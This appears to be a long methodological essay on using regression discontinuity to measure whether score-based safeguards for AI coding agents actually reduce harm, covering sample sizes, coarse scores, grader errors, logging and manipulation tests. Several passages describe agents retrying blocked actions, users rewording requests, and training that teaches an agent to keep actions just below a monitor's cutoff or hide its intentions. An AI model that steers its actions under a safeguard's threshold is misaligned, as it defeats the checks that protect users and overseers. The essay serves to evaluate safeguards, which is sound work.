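|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate of 3%, to within 1 point | 1,100 | 4,500 | 9 million |
| Harm rate of 0.3%, to within 0.1 points | 11,500 | 46,000 | 92 million |
| Net effect of −2.1 points, to within 1 point | 1,800 on each side | 7,300 on each side | 15 million |

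In each of the first two rows, the window has to contain nearly 140 actions that did harm. An operator whose safeguard works well may never see that many.

Estimating the net effect takes more data because both fitted lines have sampling error. The last row assumes a sharp design, with 0.05% of checked actions in the window on each side of the cutoff. If reaching the cutoff raises the chance of a block by only 85 percentage points, estimating the effect of a block with the same margin takes 38% more actions than in the sharp design. If reaching a first-stage cutoff raises that chance by five points, the estimate takes 400 times as many actions as in the sharp design.

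### Why few actions score near the cutoff

The 0.05% is an assumption, since no operator appears to have published the real share, but it is plausible. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex's reviewer denied about 1% of the actions it checked. If a scored safeguard also blocked 1% of actions, and their scores were spread evenly from 0.80 to 1.00, each band 0.01 wide would hold 0.05% of checked actions. The band just below the cutoff might hold about the same. Only 7.2% of Codex's actions went to the reviewer, so at that rate 9 million checked actions would require 125 million actions in total.

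Most agent actions are harmless, so most scores lie far below any sensible cutoff. Trębacz and colleagues found too few dangerous cases in OpenAI's internal traffic to test the reviewer properly, so they added synthetic ones. These help test detection, but they provide no data on harm in real sessions.

Training also leaves few scores in the middle of the scale. The usual training penalty for a dangerous example is −log(s), where s is the score. The penalty is 0.22 at a score of 0.80 and 0.01 at 0.99, so training keeps pushing the score up even after the classifier labels the example correctly. It pushes the scores of harmless examples towards zero.

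Guard models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. For several, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most predictions had a confidence between 90% and 100%.

Reasoning before the verdict may leave even fewer scores near the cutoff. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from one reasoning guard were at zero or one. Na's own guard, which gives a score in a single pass without reasoning, spread its scores over the range. This is only one reasoning guard, and it screens conversations, not agent actions. But if a two-stage safeguard such as auto mode takes its score from the reasoning stage, there might be almost no scores near the cutoff.

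Regression discontinuity doesn't require a calibrated score. A score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the cases that score 0.80 turn out to be dangerous. A score of 0.80 can instead go with a harm rate of 3%, as in the invented example, as long as the rate changes smoothly with the score. Even an accurate guard can be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guards it tested, was also among those with less reliable confidence, and made more errors at confidence above 90%.

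Recalibration can't solve the shortage of data either. It stretches parts of the scale and compresses others but keeps the actions in the same order, so the same actions remain closest to the cutoff. The operator can get more data by widening the window. A window ten times as wide would hold at least ten times as many actions if scores below the cutoff are at least as common as those next to it, but the bias from fitting a straight line to a curve could be 100 times as large.

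### Scores with only a few values

The continuity argument relies on actions that score arbitrarily close to the cutoff. A safeguard that uses a language model's whole-number rating of danger from 1 to 10 has no such actions. If it blocks at 8 or above, the nearest allowed actions score 7.

Suppose the log is so large that sampling error is negligible, and the harm rates are 0.5% at a score of 5, 1.0% at 6 and 2.0% at 7. The estimated rate at 8 still depends on the curve the analyst chooses.

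| Curve | Estimated harm rate at 8 |
|---|---|
| Flat beyond 7 | 2.0% |
| Straight line fitted to all three points | 2.7% |
| Straight line through 6 and 7 | 3.0% |
| Quadratic through all three points | 3.5% |
| Doubling with each step | 4.0% |

More data would not narrow this range. *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable* (Kolesár and Rothe, 2016) proposes confidence intervals that allow for it. In one version, the analyst sets a limit M on the curve's second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends. The line through 6 and 7 can then miss the true rate at 8 by at most M. With M at one percentage point per squared step, the interval runs from 2% to 4%, before any sampling error. The three observed rates require an M of at least 0.5, but they can't show that any particular limit is large enough, so the analyst has to defend the choice.

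Economists had often handled coarse scores by treating all cases with the same score as one cluster when calculating the standard error. Kolesár and Rothe tested this on the wages of 170,693 American men, using the 40th birthday as a fake treatment whose true effect is zero. They drew thousands of random samples and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained zero. With ages within five years of 40 and a quadratic curve, the clustered intervals did so only about 60% of the time, while ordinary robust intervals came close to 95%. When they fitted a straight line to all ages from 16 to 64, both kinds of interval fell far short of 95% in large samples, because the relationship between age and wages is curved.

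Asking a model to score on a finer scale may not produce finer scores. *Beyond 0–100* (Yuyang Dai and Yuxia Wang, 2026) asked six models to state their confidence in answers to test questions as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) found between 1 and 13 distinct confidence levels available for setting a cutoff in each of 25 combinations of model and dataset.

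These studies measured confidence in answers rather than the danger of actions, but at least one agent safeguard seems to have used a similar scale. In a third-party copy of Codex's open-source code, the change *guardian initial feedback / tweaks (#13897)* describes a reviewer that approved only actions with a risk score below 80. Trębacz and colleagues mention only approvals and denials, so the released version may work differently. If a model wrote out such scores, many would probably be exactly 80 and hardly any 79, so the nearest large group of allowed actions might be at 75 or 70.

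Sun and colleagues obtained finer scores by asking a model ten related questions and combining the answers with a fitted regression. This produced more than 100 levels in nearly every combination, but it required ten times as many model calls and sometimes ranked cases worse. The probability of a "yes" token is also finer than a stated number and requires only one call. The safeguard would have to act on the finer score itself, because if an analyst calculates that score afterwards, allowed and blocked actions will be mixed together on both sides of the cutoff.

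### Actions from the same session or user

The figure of 4,500 assumes independent actions, but actions in one session share a task, a codebase and a user, and some are nearly identical. In OpenAI's Codex, if a user overrides a denial, the agent can retry that exact action once. The retry goes through the reviewer again, so a log could contain the same action twice.

If each session contributes m actions whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a simple average is larger by a factor of

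1 + (m − 1)ρ

This is the worst case for a fitted line, and it occurs when all of a session's actions have the same score. With three such actions per session and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so 4,500 actions give only as much information as 2,250 independent ones. If the outcome is harm over the whole session, the correlation can be close to 1, because the actions share most of their later events.

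The analyst can avoid this by keeping only each session's first action with a score in the window, as the Facebook study did with each user's comments. Alternatively, the analyst can keep all the actions in the window and cluster the standard errors by session. Kolesár and Rothe's objection to clustering by the score does not apply here, because session clusters reflect how the data arose.

Sessions are not independent either. One engineer at Gusto had started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Suppose 50 heavy users supply 90 actions each and the correlation within a user is only 0.02. The 4,500 actions then provide as much information as about 1,600 independent ones if each user's actions have the same score, and about 3,100 if the scores within a user are unrelated. The analyst should therefore cluster by user, or by company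 if colleagues share the same systems.

### Harm that appears late

An agent may expose a password today that a thief uses next month. An analyst who counts only the harm that appears within a week would miss that theft. If 3% of actions at the cutoff eventually do harm but only 60% of that harm appears within a week, the estimate will be 1.8%, which is below the break-even rate of 2%.

The analyst should fix a follow-up period in advance, such as 60 days, and use only actions at least that old. Otherwise, recent actions will look safer than older ones because their harm has had less time to appear. If harm takes equally long to appear whether an action was allowed or blocked, a short follow-up shrinks the estimated effect of a block without changing its sign. But if allowed actions cause slow harm, such as leaks, and the alternatives agents try after a block cause quick harm, such as broken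 builds, a short follow-up could make blocking look harmful when it is not.

### Harm labels from a model

With thousands of sessions to assess, an operator will probably use a language model to decide which ones ended in harm. Even a good grader can badly overstate a low harm rate. Suppose it recognises 90% of harmful actions and wrongly labels 1% of harmless ones as harmful. If the true rate is 3%, the estimate will be about 3.7% (0.9 × 3 + 0.01 × 97). If the true rate is 0.3%, the estimate will be about 1.3%, more than four times the true rate.

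The analyst can correct for this if they know the grader's error rates, but a correction accurate to 0.1 percentage points would require people to check about 38,000 harmless actions. It takes less work to have people check every action the grader labels harmful, which would be fewer than 600 actions in a sample of 46,000 with a true harm rate of 0.3%. This removes the false alarms but does not find the harms the grader missed.

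Errors that are equally common on both sides of the cutoff do less damage to the estimated net effect. With these error rates, a true effect of −2.1 points would appear as about −1.9. Errors are more serious if the transcript shows the grader a denial, because the grader may then treat the harm as prevented and miss what the agent did next. If this lowers the rate of harm labels in blocked sessions by half a point, the estimate will include half a point of benefit that does not exist.

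Seeing the score causes a different error. A grader that treats a high score as evidence of harm will report too many harms on both sides of the cutoff, so the estimated marginal harm rate will be too high. This will not create much of a jump at the cutoff, because scores of 0.79 and 0.80 should influence the grader almost equally. The operator should therefore hide both the score and the verdict, and where possible have the grader judge the final state of the files and databases instead of the transcript. Using a different model from the classifier also helps, because the same model may misunderstand an action in the same way twice.

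The rating scale also matters. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on one from 0 to 10. Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 10 to grade the severity of harm in its comparison of real sessions, but the paper's tests did not cover harm to computer systems, so the result may not carry over. A model's ratings of the same response also vary. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models rated the same response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent one.

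### Logging the score that made the decision

If the log contains only verdicts, running the old actions through the classifier again to get scores can ruin the design. Suppose the new score differs from the original by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. An action that originally scored 0.79 and was allowed to run then has a 42% chance of a new score above 0.80. As a result, the share of blocked actions rises gradually with the new score instead of jumping at 0.80, and any jump in harm disappears too.

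*When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?* (Dong and Kolesár, 2023) gives two conditions for using an imperfect score. The recorded score must put every case on the side of the cutoff that matches the decision, and average potential outcomes must change smoothly with it. The jump then measures the effect for cases whose recorded score equals the cutoff, which can differ slightly from the effect for cases whose true score equals the cutoff. Dong and Kolesár found that 23% of the regression discontinuity papers they surveyed in leading economics journals used a score measured with error.

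Rounding is usually manageable. If the log rounds to the nearest 0.01, an action that scored 0.796 and ran appears at 0.80 among the blocked ones, so the analyst has to drop every action recorded as 0.80. If the log rounds down, 0.796 becomes 0.79, and no action crosses the cutoff. Dong and Kolesár show the effect of coarser records with data on 186,575 young people in Florida, where date of birth determined who could preregister to vote. When they used the month of birth instead of the exact day, they had to discard everyone born in the cutoff month, and the confidence intervals were generally wider.

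Errors from rescoring are harder to handle because they may have no clear limit. Dropping actions within 0.10 of the cutoff would leave most of the rest on the correct side, but it would remove the actions the method needs most. Random variation in the original score doesn't put actions on the wrong side, because that score decided whether they were blocked, and this variation can even help the comparison.

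An operator should therefore save the original score at full precision, with the cutoff in force and the version of everything that produced the score, including the prompt. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), changing only the numerical scale moved 14.2% of scores by more than 10 points out of 100. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) also found that toxicity scores varied greatly with the scale. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that rewording the content can shift a guard model's score too. The log should also record the kind of tool the agent was using, since *UniGuard* (2026) reports that an uncalibrated guard's confidence was unstable across types of interface.

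An update can also change the order of the scores. After Anthropic hardened auto mode's classifier, it caught about half of the test attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. No change to the cutoff could make the old and new versions block the same actions, because the new version rated some actions as more dangerous than the old one did and others as less dangerous.

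Classifier updates limit how much data an operator can collect on any one version. An operator that checks 100,000 actions a day needs 90 days to collect 9 million, and a 60-day follow-up delays the estimate until day 150. If the operator replaces the classifier every three months, each estimate will describe a version no longer in use. The analyst could estimate the effect separately for each version and average the results, but the average would hide any differences between versions.

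## What happens when agents and users adapt to the cutoff

Regression discontinuity works only if the actions on the two sides of the cutoff were alike before the safeguard allowed or blocked them. Agents and users can spoil the comparison by learning what the safeguard blocks and changing what they do. But some of these changes leave the two sides alike, and some are part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

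### Influence and precise control

People may influence their own scores, provided they can't control precisely which side of the cutoff they land on. Lee (2005), in *Randomized Experiments from Non-random Selection in U.S. House Elections*, derived this condition in a working paper that became a journal article in 2008. He splits the score into two parts,

S = Z + e

where Z is the predictable part, which depends on a person's abilities and choices, and e is chance. A student who works hard for a scholarship exam raises Z, but luck still decides which questions come up. If the pass mark is 70, a student of roughly that standard is about as likely to score just below it as just above it. The condition fails when e disappears. Lee imagines students who know for certain which of their answers are right and care only about the scholarship. They would stop after the 70th correct answer, so many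 students would score exactly 70 and hardly any 69.

To see why a little chance is enough, let W stand for everything about an action that was settled before it received its score: the task, the user, the agent and the harm the action would do. By Bayes' rule, the share of type w among actions with score s is

P(W = w | S = s) = f(s | w) · P(W = w) / f(s)

where f(s | w) is the density of scores for that type and f(s) is the density for all actions. If no type's density jumps at the cutoff, the mix of types can't jump there either. Average potential outcomes then pass smoothly through the cutoff, which is the continuity assumption.

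Lee applied this to elections, where the vote depends on a candidate's experience and effort but also on election-day weather. Fraud breaks the condition if party workers know the true count and discard opposing ballots only when their side is losing, because the winners of close races will then differ from the losers. But the condition still holds if the fraud has to stop once 90% of the ballots are counted, because chance affects the last 10%.

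McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, calls these two situations complete and partial manipulation, and notes that usually only the complete kind causes trouble. The amount of chance also matters. If chance moves an action's score by only 0.001, actions on the two sides of the cutoff may be alike only within about 0.001 of it, and very few actions score that close.

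### Before and after the first score

An agent that knows nothing about the score meets Lee's condition easily. Two agents doing equally dangerous things will choose different file names and split the work into different steps. These details push the score up or down a little, even if the classifier always gives the same input the same score. Neither agent is trying to land on a particular side of 0.80, so chance decides which of them the safeguard blocks.

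An agent that retries after a denial also meets the condition on its first attempt at a step. The retry is different, because it happens only after a block and the agent now knows that its first version scored too high. In auto mode, for instance, the agent can keep trying other approaches until it reaches the limit on denials. Whatever it does in that time results from the block, so it belongs in the net effect. It doesn't make the two sides of the cutoff less comparable as long as the analyst sorts cases by the first-attempt score, the score of the agent's first try at a step.

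Training is harder to deal with because it acts before the first score. If a developer trains an agent with the safeguard on and rewards it for finishing tasks, training favours actions that pass, since blocked actions don't help. This may make the agent's actions milder, or only make them look milder to the classifier. In both cases the comparison stays valid if the scores still vary by chance, but an action scoring 0.80 may now be more or less dangerous than an action with the same score from another agent.

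The comparison fails if the agent learns to predict the score well enough to keep some of its actions just below the cutoff. Suppose that without such training, 1,000 actions would have scored just below 0.80 and 1,000 just above, with 30 harmful ones in each group. Training moves 20 harmful and 100 benign actions from above to below. The log then contains 1,120 actions just below the cutoff, of which 50 do harm, so the analyst estimates a marginal harm rate of 4.5%. Only 10 of the 880 actions still above the cutoff would do harm, or 1.1%, but the analyst can't learn this from the log because the safeguard blocks them all. Sorting by first-attempt score doesn't help, because training has already changed the first attempts.

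Such training effects are a realistic concern. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a model could learn to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving when training penalised it for reasoning that a monitor flagged.

A user may reword a request before or after it is first scored. A user who words a request carefully without knowing its score can influence the score but not control it exactly, which Lee's condition allows. Facebook users presumably did not know a comment's score before posting it, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no sign that users had reworded comments to get below the cutoff. If a user rewords a request after a denial, the change is a consequence of the block, like an agent's retry.

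The log may not show it that way, however, because a user who gives up on a blocked session and starts a new one with a reworded request creates what looks like a first attempt. The analyst would have to link the two sessions to know that a block came first. Even a sincere clarification, such as the user making clear that they want the branch overwritten, moves the action across the cutoff, and only users who had been blocked had a reason to make it.

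### A worked example of retries

Suppose agents make 1,000 first attempts that score just below the cutoff of 0.80 and 1,000 that score just above it, and 30 in each group are harmful. No session contains any other harm. The safeguard blocks the 1,000 above the cutoff. The agents then retry 27 of the harmful blocked actions and 485 of the benign ones in a slightly different form. All 512 retries score just below 0.80 and run, and the agents abandon the other 488 actions.

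The log now holds 1,000 first attempts and 512 retries that ran just below the cutoff. Of these 1,512 actions, 57 did harm, a rate of 3.8%. An analyst who treats every action as a separate case would report 3.8% as the marginal harm rate, although the true rate for first attempts is 3.0%. The estimate is too high because agents retried 90% of the harmful actions but only 50% of the benign ones.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the agents make the same 512 retries but heed the denials, so that only 5 of the retries are still harmful. The pool below the cutoff then contains 35 harmful actions out of 1,512, or 2.3%.

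| | 27 retries harmful | 5 retries harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate of all actions that ran just below the cutoff | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| Session harm, first attempt just below | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Session harm, first attempt just above | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Net effect of the block, by first-attempt score (percentage points) | −0.3 | −2.5 |
| Estimated net effect if every attempt is a separate case (percentage points) | −1.1 | −1.8 |

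Sorting sessions by first-attempt score shows how much harm the block prevented. When 27 retries are harmful, 3.0% of sessions just below the cutoff end in harm, compared with 2.7% just above it. The block stops 30 harmful actions, but 27 of them happen on retry, so it prevents only 3. When only 5 retries are harmful, the block prevents 25 of the 30.

The pooled harm rate is therefore misleading, because it is higher when the block is nearly useless and lower when the block works well. It can also lead to the wrong decision. If a harm is 50 times as bad as a lost benign action, as in the earlier example, a net effect of −2.5 points is worth 1.25 lost benign actions per block. That is more than the 0.97 lost, so blocking is worthwhile. The pooled estimate of −1.8 points is worth only about 0.91, so an operator relying on it would stop blocking at the cutoff.

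### Retries that land by chance

Retries can do damage even if the agent has no control over the new score, as Ishihara and Sawada (2020) show in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*. Their example is an exam that students may retake only if they fail. Nobody can guarantee a pass by retaking it, so Lee's worry about precise control doesn't arise. But some students who failed move up, while none who passed move down. In an earlier version of the paper, Ishihara and Sawada call this a precise decision, because whether people try again depends exactly on which side of the cutoff they first landed on, even though they can't choose where they land.

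An analyst of a safeguard would run into this problem by keeping only the last attempt at each step. Suppose the same 512 retries land by chance, half just below the cutoff and half just above it. They replace first attempts that were all above the cutoff, so the analyst is left with 1,256 actions below it and 744 above it (the 488 abandoned actions and 256 retries). The two sides no longer contain the same mix of actions, even though the agents weren't aiming for either side.

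Choosing at random whom to offer a retake wouldn't solve the problem either. A student who lands near the pass mark on the second try may have failed badly on the first, and so may differ from one who landed there on the first try. In the same way, an agent's retry that scores 0.79 may follow a first attempt that scored 0.95. Suppose 100 such retries join the 1,512 actions just below the cutoff in the worked example, and 20 of them are harmful because the underlying tasks were more dangerous. The harm rate in the pool rises from 3.8% to 4.8%, even though first attempts at 0.80 are no different from before.

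Ishihara and Sawada also count missing outcomes as a form of this selection. They re-examined a study of Romanian high schools, in which students rejected by a better school might be less likely to take the final exam that measured the outcome. In towns with only two schools, the original conclusion no longer held when they accounted for this. Agent users can similarly drop out of the data by running a blocked command themselves in another window. If users did this with 10 of the 27 harmful retries, the log would show harm in only 1.7% of the blocked sessions instead of 2.7%. The block would then appear to lower harm by 1.3 percentage points when it really lowered it by 0.3. Sorting by first-attempt score can't correct this, because the harm is missing from the log.

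### Testing for a jump in the number of actions

Precise manipulation usually changes how many cases score on each side of the cutoff. McCrary compares it to a drug trial in which a doctor randomly assigns patients to two waiting rooms, planning to treat only those in room A. If the patients find out, room A becomes crowded. His density test checks for this kind of crowding at a cutoff.

The analyst first draws a histogram of the scores with very narrow bars, none of which straddles the cutoff. The next step is to fit a line to the heights of the bars on each side, giving more weight to the bars nearest the cutoff. The test statistic is the difference between the logarithms of the two heights at the cutoff,

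θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

where f₊ is the height just above and f₋ the height just below. A value of zero means that there is no jump.

In the worked example, the log of all attempts contains 1,000 actions just above the cutoff and 1,512 just below. If scores are spread evenly within each group, θ is ln(1,000/1,512), or −0.41. With triangular weights the standard error is about 0.09, so θ is more than four standard errors from zero and the test rejects a smooth density. Counting only first attempts, there are 1,000 actions on each side and θ is zero. The analyst can conclude that retries caused the imbalance, with no sign that anyone moved actions across the cutoff before they were first scored.

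The test has less power against the trained agent, which left 880 first attempts above the cutoff and 1,120 below. Here θ is −0.24 with a standard error of 0.10, which is only just significant even though the estimated harm rate was 50% higher than the true one.

With less data, the test can easily miss a large jump. If the log of all attempts were a tenth as large, the imbalance from retries would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and the analyst would report finding no manipulation. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 manipulation tests on data from 36 regression discontinuity publications. In over 44% of the tests, the data could not rule out an upward jump of 50% in the density, which is about the size of the jump in the retry example. He proposes requiring researchers to show that any jump is negligibly small.

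Even with unlimited data, a density test can miss manipulation if equal numbers are moved across the cutoff in each direction. McCrary describes a summer school that helps half its pupils and harms the other half equally, so its average effect is zero. Teachers who know which pupils would benefit lower the marks of some who just passed, and raise the marks of an equal number who just failed and would be harmed. The density of marks stays smooth, but the summer school appears to work because it now receives mostly pupils who benefit.

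The same could happen with a safeguard if some users wanted a block. Suppose hurried users move 20 harmful actions from just above the cutoff to just below it, while cautious users move 20 harmless actions the other way by describing them as sensitive, because they want someone to look at them. Each side still has 1,000 actions, but the harm rate just below the cutoff rises from 3.0% to 5.0%.

US House elections may be a real example. McCrary found no jump in the density of the Democratic vote share at 50%, and Lee found that districts the Democrats had barely won and barely lost looked similar beforehand. But *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design* (Caughey and Sekhon, 2011) found that bare winners of House elections from 1942 to 2008 had large advantages over their opponents in money, experience and incumbency, and that the imbalance was worse in the closest races. The density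 may be smooth because strong candidates of both parties won more than their share of close races, so that Democratic and Republican gains cancelled out.

McCrary's test did find strong evidence of manipulation in votes on bills in the House. Members vote in public, so they can make deals and keep them, and a bill's supporters can secure the last few votes they need.

According to Ishihara and Sawada, a smooth density confirms the design if all precise manipulation favours the same side. Votes on whether to form a trade union can violate this condition, because the losing side can object to how the vote was run and the authorities may order another. Either side can lose, so reruns can remove results from both sides of the 50% line. For safeguards the condition is usually plausible, because most users and agents want their actions to run. An analyst should still ask whether anyone gains from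 a block, such as a tester paid to find out what the safeguard catches.

The density can also jump at the cutoff without making the comparison invalid. In another of McCrary's examples, teachers give bonus points to a random selection of the pupils who just failed. Similarly, a safeguard's operator might save storage by keeping every blocked action and a random half of the allowed ones. The log would then contain twice as many actions just above the cutoff as just below it, but the harm rate among the logged allowed actions would still be 3.0% on average.

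Israeli schools are a less clear-cut case. A school with 41 pupils in a year group has to split them into two classes, and school heads have reasons to push enrolment past that limit. According to Ishihara and Sawada, researchers found the expected jump in enrolment, but also found that pupils' social background was unrelated to the class-size rule after controlling for a few other characteristics. The effect of smaller classes may therefore still be measurable. A rejected density test is a reason to find out who moved and why, because the answer may show that the design is still usable.

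### The dispute over the 620 credit score

Organisations can also adapt to a cutoff, and a study of American mortgages shows how this can mislead researchers even if nobody manipulates a score. Before the financial crisis, many lenders sold their mortgages to firms that bundled them into securities for investors, a practice called securitisation. Economists wanted to know whether this made lenders careless, since someone else would bear the losses.

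Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, compared mortgages to borrowers just above and just below a credit score of 620. They argued that mortgage buyers followed a rule of thumb that made them much more willing to buy loans to borrowers above 620, so a lender would have less reason to check a borrower at 621 than one at 619. Among securitized loans, those just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below, despite the borrowers' better scores. The researchers took this as strong evidence that securitization had led to lax screening.

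Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, accept that defaults jump but dispute the cause. They trace the cutoff to guidelines that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large buyers of mortgages, wrote for lenders. Lenders used the score to decide how carefully to examine applicants, so they checked borrowers just below 620 more closely. Those who still got a loan were safer than their scores suggested.

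The two explanations make different predictions about cutoffs where the chance of securitization doesn't change. If securitization causes the lax screening, defaults shouldn't jump there. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also covered loans lenders had kept, and found that lenders changed their screening at such cutoffs anyway. The jump in defaults was real, but it didn't measure the effect of securitization, because the lenders' own screening rule changed at the same score.

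The companies that use a safeguard could create the same confusion. Suppose an engineering team knows that the cutoff is 0.80 and programs its tools to make a backup whenever an action scores 0.80 or higher. If the agent then damages a file by another route, the team can restore it. The jump in harm at 0.80 combines the effects of the block and the backup, so an analyst who attributes the whole jump to the block will overstate how much blocking reduces harm.

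The density test wouldn't reveal this, because the backups don't change any scores. Bubb and Kaufman's approach might, if some teams make the same backups but have blocking switched off. Harm should still jump at 0.80 in their sessions, which would show that the backups themselves affect harm.

### When the cutoff moves

A correct estimate can stop being useful once the operator acts on it. Suppose the safeguard has always blocked at 0.80, and so few users have been blocked that nobody has learned to avoid it. The log contains 5,000 actions with scores spread evenly between 0.75 and 0.80, and the harm rate rises from 2.5% to 3.0% across that range. All of these actions ran, so the operator knows that about 138 did harm. The operator lowers the cutoff to 0.75 and expects to prevent about that many direct harms over the next 5,000 such actions.

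Many more users now have actions blocked, and some of them adapt. Ishihara and Sawada's simple model of a teacher who alters exam marks also applies here. Suppose getting an action through is worth β to a user, and lowering its score takes effort κ per step of 0.01. The user will lower the score only when the action is within β/κ steps of the cutoff. If that distance is three steps, or 0.03, the 3,000 actions that would have scored between 0.75 and 0.78 now score just below 0.75 and run. The safeguard blocks only the remaining 2,000, which include about 58 harmful actions, fewer than half the number the operator expected it to stop.

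Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification, in which the people being judged know something about the rule and can, with some effort, change their behaviour. The outcome depends on whether they change only the score or also the danger. The figure of 58 assumes that users changed only the score. If they got below 0.75 by working on a copy of the database instead of the original, their actions would have become safer, and the lower cutoff would have prevented more harm than the number of blocks suggests.

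No test on the old data would have revealed the problem to the operator. Before the move, the density was smooth at 0.80, users had no reason to care about 0.75, and the harm rates were accurate. The assumption of local policy invariance failed because users changed their behaviour when the cutoff moved.

The operator may then make things worse by reacting to the new data. The 3,000 actions that slipped under the cutoff raise the harm rate just below 0.75, which seems to justify lowering the cutoff again. Users adapt to that cutoff too. Performative prediction is the study of predictions and decision rules that change the data they are later judged on. Researchers in this field look for stable rules, such as a cutoff that is still the best choice given the behaviour it produces. Repeated adjustment can lead to a stable cutoff if behaviour changes only slightly in response to each adjustment,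 but the operator may keep overshooting if it changes a lot.

How long an estimate stays valid depends on who is adapting. Users can learn from a few denials and tell their colleagues within days. An agent with no memory between sessions can adapt only within a session, so its first attempts should stay much the same until the developer changes the model or its instructions. If the developer trained the next model with the new cutoff in place, that model may already behave differently when it is deployed.

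## Designs that remain usable when scores are manipulated

Retries are the easiest kind of adaptation to handle because the log records which attempt came first. Changes made before the first score are harder to correct for because they require either a further assumption or some deliberate randomness in what the safeguard blocks.

### Sorting by the first attempt

The precedent is research on exams that people can retake. The GED is an American certificate for people who left high school without a diploma, and anyone who fails the test can take it again. In *Labor-Market Returns to the GED Using Regression Discontinuity Analysis*, Jepsen, Mueser and Troske (2012) developed a fuzzy design that allows for retakes.

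The analyst sorts people by their first score. Those who just failed should resemble those who just passed, and any retakes are a result of failing. Many people who fail pass later, so the analyst divides the jump in earnings at the cutoff by the jump in the share of people with certificates. Jepsen and colleagues say the method suits any "retake-able" test, and warn that earlier estimates may be biased because they ignored retakes.

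With a safeguard, the analyst sorts sessions by first-attempt score and counts all the harm from that attempt onwards. It can be hard to identify the first attempt at a step, because an agent may rewrite a command so thoroughly that nobody can tell whether it is the same step. The analyst can avoid this judgement by using each session's first action that scores within the bandwidth, and dropping the session if the safeguard blocked anything earlier. Both conditions depend only on what happened before the decision being studied, so they don't bias the comparison. They needn't exclude much data either, since only about 10% of sessions at Gusto included any denial.

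The GED study's division step is less useful here. In the retry example where 27 of the 512 retries were harmful, the block lowered session harm by 0.3 percentage points and the share of steps that eventually ran from 100% to 51.2%. Dividing 0.3 by 0.488, the drop in that share, gives 0.6 points, which is the harm rate of the 488 actions that agents abandoned (3 were harmful). The division works here because each retry did what the original action would have done. In the other version of the example, agents made most of the harmful retries safe, and the division gives 2.5/0.488, or 5.1 points, for the same abandoned actions. That figure is too high because it includes harm that safer retries prevented. The undivided net effect is correct in both versions, so it is the figure to report.

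Sorting by first attempt still requires that nobody can place a first attempt precisely on one side of the cutoff, so it can't correct for manipulation in the trained agent's log.

### Dropping the actions nearest the cutoff

If the suspect scores all lie close to the cutoff, the analyst can leave them out, fit a line to the remaining cases on each side, and extend both lines across the gap. The Community Notes study used this approach, called a donut design.

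According to Noack and Rothe (2023) in *Donut Regression Discontinuity Designs*, this requires any manipulation to stay inside the gap. Cases that would have scored outside the gap without manipulation must keep their scores, and cases that would have scored inside it must remain inside. The curve on each side must also continue to the cutoff without bending more sharply than a limit the analyst sets.

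Babies who weigh less than 1,500 grams often get extra medical care. In a well-known result from data on 202,071 births, one-year mortality jumps by 0.95 percentage points at that weight (standard error 0.22). But some hospitals round weights to the nearest 100 grams, and others weigh in ounces, which produces a cluster of babies at 1,503 grams. These hospitals may differ from the rest in other ways. Excluding births within 3 grams of the cutoff reduces the estimate to 0.16 points (standard error 0.28).

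The two estimates share most of their data and the second is noisier, so a difference between them does not by itself show that rounding created the effect. It would be wrong to compare them as if they came from separate samples, and Noack and Rothe derive a test that allows for the overlap.

The donut design makes estimates less accurate even when nobody has manipulated the scores. Leaving out the 10% of the bandwidth nearest the cutoff raises the bias by 41% to 63% and the variance by 53% to 61%, depending on how the analyst weights the remaining cases. Estimating a harm rate of 3% to within one percentage point would then take about 6,900 actions instead of 4,500.

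If every action the trained agent moved had ended up between 0.79 and 0.80, a gap of 0.01 would solve the problem for the marginal harm rate. The analyst would estimate that rate from actions below 0.79, which the agent had not moved. Where the moved actions came from would not affect this estimate, but it would affect the estimate of the net effect, because actions missing from above the gap would distort the line on the right.

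An agent that rewrites an action is unlikely to target a score that close to the cutoff, though. If the new versions score anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80, most of them fall outside the gap and stay in the data. The donut is better suited to clerical problems, such as rounded scores or a cluster of ratings at exactly 80.

Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe (2020) object in *Bounds on treatment effects in regression discontinuity designs* that a donut estimate describes the cases that would score at the cutoff if nobody manipulated scores, and that such a group may never exist. Cattaneo and colleagues recommend the donut more modestly, as a check on whether a result depends on the few cases nearest the cutoff, which have the most influence on a fitted line. That seems to be the right way to use it with a safeguard.

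### Bounding the effect

Gerard and colleagues estimate how many cases were manipulated and calculate the most those cases could have distorted the result, without trying to identify which ones they are.

Their model has two groups. One group always lands on its preferred side of the cutoff, and the other behaves as an ordinary regression discontinuity requires. If everyone in the first group prefers the same side, any excess of cases on that side must come from them. For a safeguard the preferred side is normally below the cutoff, so the manipulated share of the actions just below it is

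q = 1 − f₊/f₋

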